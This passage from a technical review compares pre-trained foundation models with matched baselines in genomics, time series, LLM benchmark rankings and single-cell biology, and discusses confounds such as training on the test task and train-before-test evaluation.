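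NuTime gained the most from pre-training but was still one of the two weakest models. On the 24 datasets shared by all the methods, its mean accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 73.1% for Mantis and 75.4% for ROCKET, which uses random convolutional filters and no pre-training. The comparison probably favours ROCKET somewhat, because each pre-trained model's score is an average over four classifiers, some of which may suit that model badly. Fine-tuning might also have helped the pre-trained models more than their controls.

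### Supervised networks with proper tuning

A supervised baseline is more convincing the more effort has gone into tuning it. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024) compares pre-trained models with tuned supervised models in genomics, satellite imaging and time series, and concludes that the pre-trained models had not yet surpassed the supervised ones. In satellite imaging, pre-trained models beat standard convolutional networks, but small changes to the size and spacing of the networks' filters closed the gap.

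The time-series baseline was an autoregressive model, which predicts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. The method is very old, but with a long enough history and modern optimisation it forecast better than every open-source pre-trained model in the comparison. The whole procedure, including tuning, was 3.5 times as fast as fine-tuning any of those models once.

Supervised training compared less favourably with pre-training when there was less data. Two of the three genomic models then beat the supervised baseline, as did one pre-trained model in satellite imaging and one in time series. The genomic model that performed worst with the full data performed best with less.

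In genomics, Tang and colleagues and Patel and colleagues also found networks trained from scratch hard to beat. Karpinsky and colleagues' results show why a random-weight control can't replace such a network. Across their 28 datasets, DNABERT-2 had an average MCC of 0.669 with pre-training and 0.460 without it. ConvNova reached 0.613 without pre-training. With ConvNova in place of simple features, the split is

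0.669 − 0.613 = (0.460 − 0.613) + (0.669 − 0.460)

or 0.056 = −0.153 + 0.209. Pre-training added 0.209 to DNABERT-2, but most of this only made up for an architecture that does badly when trained from scratch. A user who could choose either architecture would gain 0.056. Pre-training ConvNova on the same data did not help, since its score with pre-training was 0.611.

The gain also varied with the task. Pre-training raised DNABERT-2's average score from 0.33 to 0.70 on protein binding sites in human DNA, but only from 0.68 to 0.71 on classifying coronavirus variants. On ten datasets of histone marks and similar features, pre-training added 0.137, more than twice the 0.059 in *Tokenization to Transfer*. The datasets may differ, but tuning probably also contributed to the gap. Karpinsky and colleagues followed DNABERT-2's existing fine-tuning protocol, while Vishniakov and colleagues searched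 for settings that suited each control.

### Pre-training on the task's own sequences

A model that does better with pre-training may still not need a large general dataset. Mupparapu, Krishnamurthy and Puduppully (2025), in *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining*, pre-trained a convolutional network to predict masked bases in just 4,780 sequences from BEND's gene-finding task, without using the labels. They then fine-tuned all its weights on four BEND tasks and compared it with the same network trained from scratch.

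| Task and score | From scratch | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gene finding, MCC | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| DNA accessibility, AUROC | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Histone marks, AUROC | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| DNA methylation, AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 |

On methylation, the pre-trained network did better with 25% of the labels than the one trained from scratch did with all of them. For gene finding, Mupparapu and colleagues also trained the network from scratch for 50 passes through the data instead of 10. It stopped improving after about 13 passes and never matched the pre-trained network, so longer training alone can't explain the gain on that task. They don't report the same check for methylation, so the extra computation in pre-training could have contributed to the gain there.

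Only the gene-finding result strictly tests pre-training on the task's own data, because the other tasks reused the same pre-trained network. The methylation result is arguably more surprising, since a few thousand sequences from a different task were enough to help.

Mupparapu and colleagues also report that their network matches or exceeds many of the genome-scale models in BEND. This comparison is unfair to the larger models, because Marin and colleagues kept those frozen, while Mupparapu and colleagues trained all the weights of their network. Even so, a frozen Nucleotide Transformer scored 0.68 on gene finding, well above 0.50, so large-scale pre-training may add something there. Adding a layer that learns which labels can follow one another raised the smaller network's score to 0.64. But neither the Nucleotide Transformer nor the network trained from scratch had this layer, so its effect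 needs separate tests.

### Is DNA too unpredictable?

In *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026) propose a reason for the limited success of DNA models. A missing word is often easy to guess from its context, but a missing stretch of DNA usually isn't. If almost any token could come next, a model learns little from being trained to predict it.

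To test this, they trained 15 BERT models with the same architecture, 90 million parameters and about 5 billion tokens of data each. Five learned from English text with byte-pair tokens, five from plant DNA with byte-pair tokens, and five from plant DNA with six-letter tokens. Each model had 4,096 tokens to choose from, so a uniform guess has an entropy of log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits. Rochkoulets and colleagues measured how far the models' predictions were from uniform:

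KL(P ‖ uniform) = 12 − H(P)

where P is the predicted distribution and H(P) is its entropy. The distance was more than 10 bits for text, about 3 bits for DNA with byte-pair tokens and less than 1 bit for DNA with six-letter tokens. The text models were therefore uncertain by less than 2 bits on average, and the DNA models by about 9 and more than 11.

The DNA models also agreed less with one another. The overlap between two models of the same kind in each token's ten nearest neighbours, measured in the first layer, was 0.54 for text and about 0.4 for DNA. Fisher information estimates how strongly the data constrain each weight. In the text models it was concentrated in the transformer layers, which relate tokens to each other, but in the DNA models it was concentrated in the first layer, which represents each token separately. Rochkoulets and colleagues suggest that the DNA models may have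 memorised tokens without learning much about how they relate to each other.

This is good evidence that predicting DNA is harder than predicting text, but weaker evidence about why DNA models do poorly on tasks, because the 15 models were not tested on any. An average over the genome can also hide a few regions, such as genes, where the sequence is more predictable and the predictions are more useful to biologists. Models that disagree about individual tokens may still produce equally useful embeddings of whole sequences.

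Better prediction doesn't guarantee better task performance either. In *BEND 2.0*, Evo 2 and another DNA model, CENO, correctly predicted 55% and 62% of the bases in one set of regulatory sequences. But their scores for mutations in those sequences barely correlated with the measured effects on gene activity (0.045 and 0.029).

Entropy also can't explain why the benefit varies so much on the same kind of data. Karpinsky and colleagues pre-trained ConvNova on the same 135 species' genomes that DNABERT-2 was pre-trained on, and only DNABERT-2 benefited. Its gain ranged from 0.03 to 0.37 across tasks. Mupparapu and colleagues found a large gain from only a few thousand sequences. High entropy probably limits what a model can learn from each token, but whether pre-training helps also depends on the architecture, the task and the number of labels. A more direct test would be to pre-train the same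 architecture on DNA of varying predictability and measure P − R on the same tasks each time.

### A checklist for a matched comparison

| What to match | What to do |
|---|---|
| Data splits | Give every method the same training, validation and test sets, and keep related sequences together. If a baseline includes pre-training on the task's own data, use only the training sequences. |
| Labels | Use the same labelled examples for every method, and count those used for tuning. List separately any tool that had already learned from similar labels elsewhere. |
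| Tuning trials | Allow each method the same number of trials and seeds, but let the learning rates differ. Repeat the search over layers and pooling for the random-weight control. |
| Trainable weights | Train the same parts of the pre-trained model and its control. If this means LoRA, also report the control with all its weights trained. |
| Compute | Train networks from scratch until their validation scores stop improving, even if this takes more passes than fine-tuning. Report the cost of pre-training separately from the cost of adapting the model. |
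| Scoring | Use the same score on the same test examples, report the difference for each dataset, and correct the p-values if the comparison covers several models. |

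## Ranking language models that have prepared differently for the test

An evaluator who trains a DNA model and a baseline on the same labelled sequences controls what both learn about the task. Evaluators don't have this control over released language models, because the developers choose the training data and often keep it secret. Developers also differ in how much of their training data resembles the tests. The result of a direct evaluation, which tests a model as released, therefore depends on both the model's general ability and how much its training prepared it for the test.

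### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test during training, which can happen without any test question leaking. Qwen 1.5's developers put instructions and answers into the pre-training data, StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pre-training data to look more like question answering, and Llama 3's developers chose their data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, but it makes comparisons hard to interpret because a weaker model can outscore a stronger one if it has had more training on the test task.

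They tested 56 base models (models without later training to follow instructions) on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They then fitted the equation

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation in pre-training and r is the accuracy of guessing. Accuracy rises at a rate α once log C passes the threshold c. N is 1 for models from after November 2023, when developers' reports began to describe these practices, and 0 for older ones. So θ is the average lead of a newer model over an older one with the same amount of pre-training computation. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

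Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant, because the older models had gained much more from the fine-tuning. Accuracy still rose steadily with pre-training computation, so the fine-tuning had not brought every model to the same level. Tuning the learning rate for only the newer models did not restore their lead on MMLU.

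The table shows these results and those of two further experiments. All gaps are in percentage points.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Gap in direct evaluation | Gap after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without deliberate task training | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without deliberate task training | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
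| Newer and older models | ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models | HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

In the first of these experiments, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately gave some of the older models task training. This created a gap like the one between the generations, and the shared fine-tuning then removed it.

The second experiment used ARC, a set of school questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. These are usually scored by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it the options. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead. They had a large lead when the prompt listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does. Memorised questions should have helped in both formats, so practice with multiple choice better explains the lead. Scoring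 MMLU without showing the options also reduced the newer models' lead on that test to less than a point.

Newer models may still be the better choice. Someone who uses them as released gets the extra 19 points on maths problems. They also tend to be smaller for the same amount of pre-training computation, so they are cheaper to run. For example, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matches Llama 2 with 70 billion. But a little fine-tuning could also give the older models most of the apparent progress per unit of computation. On MMLU, the improvement in the best accuracy for a given amount of computation shrank about sixfold after the adjustment.

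Time-series models have a similar problem. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests two leading forecasting models, Chronos 2 and TTM-R3-PT, both pre-trained on part of the benchmark's training data. It therefore compares each model only with its fine-tuned version, and warns that the overlap matters more in zero-shot rankings of different models.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

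On some benchmarks, models score at chance until they reach a certain scale, then improve sharply. Researchers call such abilities emergent, and the threshold c in the equation marks where they begin. Among the older models, the threshold on MMLU was about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the computation used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, it fell to about 5.6 × 10²⁰, close to the computation used to train the 410-million-parameter Pythia. The linear fit between accuracy and log C also improved, from an R² of 0.63 to 0.95.

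Much of what looked like a missing ability in the smaller models was therefore a lack of practice with the task. On MMLU, the sharp rise remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which takes the model's probabilities into account. The sudden jumps there cannot be due only to accuracy giving no credit for nearly correct answers, the explanation others have offered. Fine-tuning lowered the threshold about 23-fold but did not remove it, so evaluators could see the ability in much smaller models and extrapolate from them.

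### Train-before-test, step by step

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) turned this adjustment into a general procedure and tested whether it makes benchmarks agree on which models are better.

1. They chose 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each, in areas from grammar to medicine. Most are multiple choice.
2. They chose 61 models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Some were base models and others had learned to follow instructions.
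3. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training set, using LoRA and three learning rates, and kept the version with the best validation score. This gave 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models.
4. They scored each of these on the test set of its benchmark, with no examples in the prompt, and ranked the 61 models on every benchmark.
5. They computed Kendall's tau between the rankings for all 276 pairs of benchmarks, and did the same for direct evaluation.

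A made-up example with four models shows how uneven preparation can lower tau.

| Model | Benchmark 1, direct | Benchmark 2, direct | Benchmark 1, fine-tuned | Benchmark 2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 55 | 78 | 75 |
| B | 64 | 66 | 74 | 76 |
| C | 58 | 48 | 70 | 68 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 62 | 64 |

In direct evaluation, both benchmarks rank A above C, B above C and B above D. Their rankings differ for A and B, A and D, and C and D, so tau is (3 − 3) / 6 = 0. After fine-tuning, the rankings differ only for A and B, which raises tau to about 0.67. Model D had already been trained for the second benchmark, so it gains only 4 points there from fine-tuning, while A and C gain 20.

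With the real models, fine-tuning raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76, and tau rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Without ties, two rankings with a given tau agree on the order of a share (1 + tau) / 2 of model pairs. On average, two benchmarks therefore agreed on about 76% of model pairs in direct evaluation and 88% after fine-tuning, so the disagreements halved. (A 2025 preprint of *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* has slightly lower figures, 0.51 and 0.74.) Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised the average tau only to 0.61, so it seems to be a weaker form of preparation.

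Zhang and colleagues also looked for a single factor behind the scores. Principal component analysis approximates the table of 61 models and 24 benchmarks by

score of model i on benchmark j ≈ mⱼ + uᵢwⱼ

where mⱼ is the benchmark's average, uᵢ is one number for each model and wⱼ is one weight for each benchmark. This first component explained 70% of the variance in direct evaluation and 86% after fine-tuning. Among the Qwen models alone, its share rose from 74% to 93%. The number uᵢ tended to be higher for models with more pre-training computation.

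To check whether fine-tuning had created this agreement by making the models more alike, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the base models predicted new text from 2025 before any fine-tuning. The rankings from this test had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, so most of the order was there beforehand. Someone choosing a base model to fine-tune could start with this test, which takes much less compute. It works less well for models that have learned to follow instructions, where the average tau was 0.51.

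### How far the result reaches

Most users choose between models that fit their hardware, and such models are often of similar size. The agreement was much weaker among these.

| Parameters | Average tau, direct | Average tau, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

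A tau of 0.28 means that two benchmarks rank 64% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for random rankings. Zhang and colleagues expected a drop, since size and computation account for most of the differences between models. That explanation is fair, but it also means that much of the 0.76 unsurprisingly reflects big models beating small ones. Fine-tuning still helps, since it raised the agreement in every size group.

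The choice of benchmarks could have favoured the result. Of the 37 benchmarks with enough training data, Zhang and colleagues dropped five because more than 20% of the models did not improve with fine-tuning. The procedure may work worst on these five. The researchers dropped seven others, which require written answers, because of their cost and because they were too hard for the smallest models. However, they also dropped one whose direct ranking correlated negatively with nearly all the others. Keeping it would have lowered the average for direct evaluation and perhaps made the improvement look larger.

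The models are also old. All came out before 2025, and none has more than 14 billion parameters, so we can learn little from the study about today's strongest models, which often work as agents on tasks that take hours. Repeating the study on those models would be difficult because some companies restrict fine-tuning and many newer benchmarks have no training set.

Agreement between benchmarks is also not enough to make a ranking useful. Ranking models by their number of parameters would give a tau of 1 between any two benchmarks, but would not distinguish between models of the same size. For someone who plans to fine-tune, it is more useful that a model's rank after fine-tuning on one task helps predict its rank after fine-tuning on another. LM-Harmony, a leaderboard built on train-before-test, is meant for such users. It is based on the view that direct evaluation can favor a weak model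 that has prepared for the test over a strong one that has not.

But many people use models without fine-tuning them, and for them the cramming may be what they need. Zhang and colleagues reply that the two evaluations "serve distinct purposes". Direct evaluation measures whether a model is ready for use, while train-before-test measures its potential after adaptation. This seems right, and it means neither ranking is a correction of the other. Zhang and colleagues add that it isn't safe to choose a model by its results on a benchmark close to one's own application, since even benchmarks of the same skill often rank models differently in direct evaluation. That is a good reason for users who won't fine-tune to test models on their own data, but it doesn't make the fine-tuned ranking more relevant to them.

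The amount of fine-tuning data can change the ranking too. *No Second Run* (2026) fine-tunes different base models on the same data and measures how much each model's score rises with every tenfold increase in data. Suppose one model scores 45 after 1,000 examples and gains 4 points per tenfold increase, while another scores 42 and gains 8. After 10,000 examples, the second leads 50 to 49. Evaluators with the resources should therefore fine-tune with at least two amounts of data.

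### Alignment without a labelled training set

Train-before-test needs suitable training data, which often doesn't exist, and the score can depend heavily on which data the evaluator picks. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

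One proposed method uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, in two stages. In the first, the model trains on a single labelled example, mainly to learn the format of the task. In the second, it answers each test question 32 times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. The second stage uses the test questions but not their labels. Accuracy on MATH500 varied by less than 1 point across three choices of the labelled example.

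The procedure raised the correlation between model rankings on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, from 0.58 to 0.91. On GSM8K it took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, compared with 32 times for ordinary fine-tuning. Training on the test questions might have inflated the scores, so Wang and Heckel also trained several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

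The most striking result concerns models trained specially for mathematical reasoning. According to published scores, variants of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math were on average 27 points more accurate than the base model. The gap almost disappeared after every model had gone through the two stages, though one variant, trained on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept a consistent lead.

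Wang and Heckel conclude that many of the reported gains came from familiarity with the task and not from better reasoning. The experiment shows that the base model could catch up with little training and almost no labels. But the second stage trained the model on maths problems for 300 steps, which could have improved its reasoning as well as its familiarity with the format. The comparison can't separate the two effects. The published scores also came from other papers, whose test conditions may have differed.

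The procedure also raised scores on a medical benchmark with no training set, in which the model reads a patient's records and names the disease. Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9% to 42.3%, and MedGemma-3-4B from 69.4% to 86%. Without the first stage, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because unanimous answers always earn the reward. The method is also poorly suited to tasks such as programming, where two correct answers can look quite different.

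### Whether developers would still train for the test

If an evaluator fine-tunes every model before testing it, which Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) call "tune-before-test", developers might train even harder for the test beforehand. *Leaderboard Incentives* studies this as a game. The evaluator first announces how much fine-tuning every model will get. Each developer then decides how much extra training to do for the benchmark, and receives a reward that depends on the model's rank, minus the cost of the training. In a Nash equilibrium, no developer would gain by changing only their own choice.

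Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place 40, each training step costs 1, and the second-placed model needs 18 steps to overtake the first. Its developer, the challenger, trains it because spending 18 would gain 60. The leading model's developer could respond with enough training to make overtaking cost more than 60. The challenger would then give up, the leader would stop because its training was no longer needed, and the challenger would start again, so no combination of choices is stable. If the evaluator's fine-tuning raises the cost of overtaking above 60 from the beginning, neither developer has a reason to train.

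In general, there is an equilibrium only if

c(eᵣ) ≥ Rᵣ₋₁ − Rᵣ for every rank r from 2 down to the last,

where eᵣ is the extra training that the model in rank r needs to overtake the one above it, c is the cost of that training and R is the reward for each rank. This equilibrium is unique. No developer does any extra training, and the ranking follows the models' underlying quality. Chen and colleagues also prove that more fine-tuning by the evaluator never makes overtaking easier.

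The proof depends on several assumptions:

- With equal training for the benchmark, a better model always scores higher.
- Further training brings diminishing returns, and scores level off.
- The extra training that a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises.
- The cost of each additional unit of training never falls.
- Developers know the quality of each other's models, scores contain no noise, and the rule for ties does not favour the weaker model.

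The first assumption fails if learning curves cross, as in the example with 1,000 and 10,000 training examples. It also builds in much of the conclusion, because it defines the better model as the one that scores higher after equal preparation. So the proof helps explain developers' incentives, but it can't show that the fine-tuned ranking measures what users care about. The abstract of *Leaderboard Incentives* also slightly overstates the result in claiming that current benchmarks have no equilibrium. The theorem establishes this only for benchmarks where some developer can overtake a rival for less than the higher rank is worth. That condition is plausible for crowded leaderboards, but the rewards and costs are hard to measure.

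Chen and colleagues estimated how much extra training a model would need to overtake another, using five sizes of Qwen2.5 on Winogrande, a test of whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without fine-tuning by the evaluator, 18 training steps were enough to change the ranking. If the evaluator first fine-tuned every model for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would take at least 384,668 more. The direction of this effect is more believable than its size, because the second number is extrapolated from curves fitted to only 3,000 steps and is very uncertain. The five models also differ greatly in size, whereas real competitors are often close in quality and could overtake each other more easily.

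### When a model fails a safety test

A failure under direct evaluation is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. The model may be able to do the task but be unfamiliar with its format, as with the small models that scored at chance on MMLU until they had some practice. This matters for safety because evaluators often try to show that a model can't do something dangerous. *No Second Run* warns that a single evaluation protocol may underestimate what a model can do. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, suggest that it may be better, for purposes such as safety, to predict capabilities from models that have all had the same task-specific fine-tuning. Evaluators may therefore also test a model after fine-tuning, especially if users will be able to fine-tune it themselves. A failure after fine-tuning is stronger evidence, although more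 or different training might still succeed. A success shows that the model can acquire the capability with that much training, but not that the released model already has it.

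## Diagnosing a disagreement between regimes: single-cell gene-expression models

The developers of scGPT and Geneformer reported strong results after fine-tuning. For example, the review *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* reports that scGPT labelled cells from a multiple sclerosis dataset with an accuracy of 0.875 and a macro-F1 of 0.732. The lower macro-F1 suggests more mistakes on rare cell types. In *Current opinions on large cellular models*, Geneformer's lead developer claims that the model "consistently boosted predictive accuracy" on a range of tasks, both zero-shot and after fine-tuning with limited data.

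The fine-tuned results and Kedzierska and colleagues' poor zero-shot results can both be right, because they come from different regimes and are mostly compared with different baselines. Later studies ran more of the missing comparisons.

### Clustering without labels

Kedzierska and colleagues used five sets of human cells: one from the pancreas, two from blood and two large atlases that cover many tissues. They compared the models with three baselines. The simplest, HVG, is the activity of the 2,000 most highly variable genes. Harmony reduces each cell's gene activities to a short list of numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), then adjusts those numbers so that cells from different batches overlap. scVI is a small neural network that users train on their own dataset.

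The main score was the average of silhouette width, the adjusted Rand index and normalised mutual information, which, like the adjusted Rand index, measures how well clusters match known cell types. Overall, HVG beat both pre-trained models on all three measures. scGPT beat every baseline on a blood dataset of about 12,000 cells, but trailed both Harmony and scVI on the other four datasets.

Kedzierska and colleagues also measured how well each embedding mixes cells of the same type from different batches. Geneformer did worst. On the pancreas data, which came from five sources, its embeddings grouped cells mainly by batch, much as k-means did in the four-group example. Batch explained a larger share of the variance in Geneformer's embeddings than in the original data. scGPT did better, and it beat at least one of Harmony and scVI on each of the two atlases.

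HVG had the best batch scores on all five datasets, but this result is less convincing than its lead in clustering. In one part of the batch score, a silhouette width near 0 counts as good mixing. With 2,000 noisy coordinates, most distances between cells are similar, which pulls silhouette widths towards 0 even if the batches are not well mixed. The same noise should lower HVG's clustering scores, because it makes cell types harder to separate.

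Harmony and scVI had an advantage over the pre-trained models, because Kedzierska and colleagues fitted them to each test dataset and gave them the batch labels. The researchers defend this on practical grounds, since a biologist can often train a small model more easily than fine-tune a large one. This is a good answer for someone choosing a tool, because neither method needs cell-type labels and users normally know which batch a cell came from. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether the models learned anything from pre-training. However, HVG, which involves no training, still did better than the pre-trained models.

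The pre-trained models may have had an advantage of their own, since their pre-training data included some of the test data. scGPT's included both atlases, and Geneformer's included part of the pancreas data. But neither model consistently beat the baselines on data it was pre-trained on. The results on the pancreas data were also similar when Kedzierska and colleagues removed the overlapping part. Overlap can't explain scGPT's success on the smaller blood dataset, which was not in its pre-training data, but might explain the model's better batch scores on the atlases.

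To measure the effect of pre-training, they compared a random-weight scGPT with three versions pre-trained on different data: 814,000 kidney cells, 10.3 million blood and bone marrow cells, and 33 million human cells of many kinds. All three had a higher median clustering score than the random-weight version, but the one trained on 33 million cells scored slightly below the blood and bone marrow version, even on other tissues. DenAdel, Hughes and colleagues, in *Evaluating the role of pre-training dataset size and diversity*, pre-trained 375 models and also found that performance tends to level off as the pre-training data grows.

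Pre-training may not have helped more because predicting masked genes is a poor way to learn cell embeddings, or because the models had not learned to predict genes well. Kedzierska and colleagues tested the second explanation by asking the models to reconstruct each cell's gene expression. Without its cell embedding, scGPT predicted roughly the average value whatever the true one was, and its error was larger than if it had always predicted the mean. Using the cell embedding improved its predictions only slightly. Geneformer's predicted gene rankings had a median correlation of 0.56 with the true ones.

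This is some evidence that the models had not learned their pre-training task well. But the test left every gene unmasked, to give the models as much information as possible. Masked training usually scores a model only on the masked genes, so it does little to teach the model to copy the unmasked ones. A test on masked genes would be more convincing.

### Thirteen models in three regimes

Kedzierska and colleagues tested only one regime. In *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in three regimes, using more than 50 datasets in total. The table shows their main results for cell types.

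| Test | Baseline | Baseline's result | Pre-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, 13 datasets | 50 principal components of the 2,000 most variable genes | Second overall | Only SCimilarity ranked higher |
| 1-shot, six datasets | Raw gene expression | Accuracy of 0.54 | Many did better |
| 5-shot, same datasets | Raw gene expression | Accuracy of 0.88 | A few kept a small lead |
| Fine-tuned | The same principal components, with a small trained network | Accuracy of about 98%, second overall | Most reached 98% or more |

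In the zero-shot test on stomach cells, SCimilarity had an adjusted Rand index of 0.68, PCA 0.65, and the next-best models about 0.57. But SCimilarity's lead is weak evidence for pre-training on unlabelled cells, because its developers trained it with cell-type labels, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis*.

PCA was also hard to beat in other zero-shot tests. Hou and colleagues used nine datasets to test whether embeddings preserve the order of cells as they develop. scFoundation did slightly better than PCA overall, but PCA preserved the neighbourhoods of cells much better in one example, scoring 0.95 against scFoundation's 0.72. None of the 13 models beat PCA on spatial data, which records where in a tissue each measurement was made. This was a difficult transfer because the models were trained mainly on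 cells separated from their tissue, and some spatial methods measure only a few hundred genes.

For the few-shot tests, Hou and colleagues repeatedly drew five cell types at random, with one or five labelled cells of each. They assigned each of the other cells to the type with the nearest average, measured by cosine distance. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. With one labelled cell per type, raw expression did much better than guessing but worse than many of the models. With five, it did almost as well as the best of them.

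Noise probably explains much of this. A single cell's measured expression varies a lot by chance, and averaging five cells reduces the variance of independent noise to a fifth, so an embedding that filters out noise would help most when there is only one example. Pre-training doesn't guarantee an improvement, since CellFM, scBERT, GenePT-w and CELLama did substantially worse than raw expression overall. The test is also easier than most annotation, because five randomly chosen cell types are often quite different.

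"Fine-tuning" meant different things for different models. For SCimilarity, UCE, GenePT-w and PCA, Hou and colleagues trained only a small network on fixed embeddings, which is probing. For scFoundation, they added a linear head and also trained the last two layers of the encoder. They used the developers' training script for scGPT, and they trained CELLama on a sample of 10,000 cells, following its developers' procedure.

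Geneformer's standard procedure searches over many training settings, including the random seed. Hou and colleagues thought this unsuitable for a standard benchmark, so they used one learning rate and one seed. This could have lowered Geneformer's score, although most methods scored 98% or more, which left little room to improve.

The results therefore can't show how much training more of the weights helps. With enough labelled cells of this kind, though, a user could get about 98% accuracy from PCA and a small classifier, without a pre-trained model.

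### Annotation without pre-training

Other researchers had already questioned the fine-tuned results. *A Deep Dive into Single-Cell RNA Sequencing Foundation Models* compares scGPT and scBERT, an earlier model pre-trained on 1.12 million cells, with logistic regression on gene expression, a simple method that proved hard to beat. The regression uses only some of the genes because its penalty pushes most of the weights to zero.

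The comparison includes what the paper calls a few-shot setting. According to the accompanying code (Boiarsky 2024, *sc foundation eval*), this meant training scBERT on 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the labelled data. The dataset has about 68,000 blood cells, so even 10% of the training set is several thousand cells, and the setting tests whether a model needs fewer labels but not whether it can learn from a handful.

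The code also includes versions of both models without pre-training. scGPT has two such versions, one that freezes the weights before the final decoder and one that trains them. Training them is fairer to the control. The fine-tuning script for scBERT trains only the last transformer layer, the final normalisation and the head, so "fine-tuned" here again means most of the pre-trained weights stayed fixed.

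In *Deeper evaluation of a single-cell foundation model*, Boiarsky, Singh and colleagues later reproduced scBERT's published results and added baselines and ablations (tests with parts of the model or its training removed). scBERT's developers, Yang, Wang and colleagues, replied in 2024 that logistic regression must assign every cell to a known type, while scBERT can label an unfamiliar cell "unknown". This difference matters to a biologist looking for new cell types, but it's a weak argument for pre-training. scBERT's published code leaves a cell unassigned if its highest class probability is below a threshold, and the same rule works with logistic regression. A fair test would compare how well the two methods recognise unfamiliar cells when both use such a threshold.

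Liu and colleagues ran a broader evaluation of eleven models on eight tasks and 29 datasets, though technical problems prevented a full test of one model, GeneCompass. They ranked scGPT, Geneformer and CellFM highest for combined performance and ease of use, but found that specialised methods often did as well or better.

scGPT corrected batch effects better than Harmony on only 2 of 11 datasets. Only Harmony and ResPAN, another specialised method, improved on the raw data on average. An older version of scGPT, pre-trained on less data, did better than the newer one. These results broadly agree with those of Kedzierska and colleagues, even though Liu and colleagues used each model's default settings, which for scGPT included fine-tuning.

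The low average scores of CellLM and scFoundation on cell types are harder to interpret, because they are mainly due to the models failing to run on several datasets. These failures matter when choosing a tool, but they don't measure the quality of the models' embeddings.

### Predicting the effects of changing genes

A similar dispute concerns experiments that switch genes on or off and measure how the activity of other genes changes. Running every possible experiment would be too expensive, so a model that could predict the results would be useful. The scGPT and scFoundation papers claimed that their models could do this.

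Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested this with data in which researchers had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. They trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and tested them on the other half, using five random splits.

Their main baseline assumes that the effects of two genes simply add up:

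predicted expression with A and B = expression with A + expression with B − expression with neither

Suppose a gene's expression on a logarithmic scale is 2.0 normally, 2.6 with A activated and 2.3 with B activated. The baseline predicts 2.6 + 2.3 − 2.0 = 2.9 when both are activated. It uses no data from pairs, yet all five pre-trained single-cell models and two other neural networks had substantially larger errors.

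The additive baseline can't predict interactions, where the effect of activating two genes together differs from the sum of their separate effects, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested interaction prediction separately. None of the models found interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change from normal cells. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT didn't vary with which genes had been activated.

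They also tested predictions for single genes that were missing from the training data. None of the neural networks consistently beat a linear model or the average of the training results. With gene embeddings from scGPT or scFoundation, the linear model beat the average, but it did not consistently beat the same model with embeddings computed from the training data. A linear model pre-trained on similar experiments in another type of cell made the best predictions. Pre-training on data from similar experiments can therefore help here, while pre-training on ordinary cells added little.

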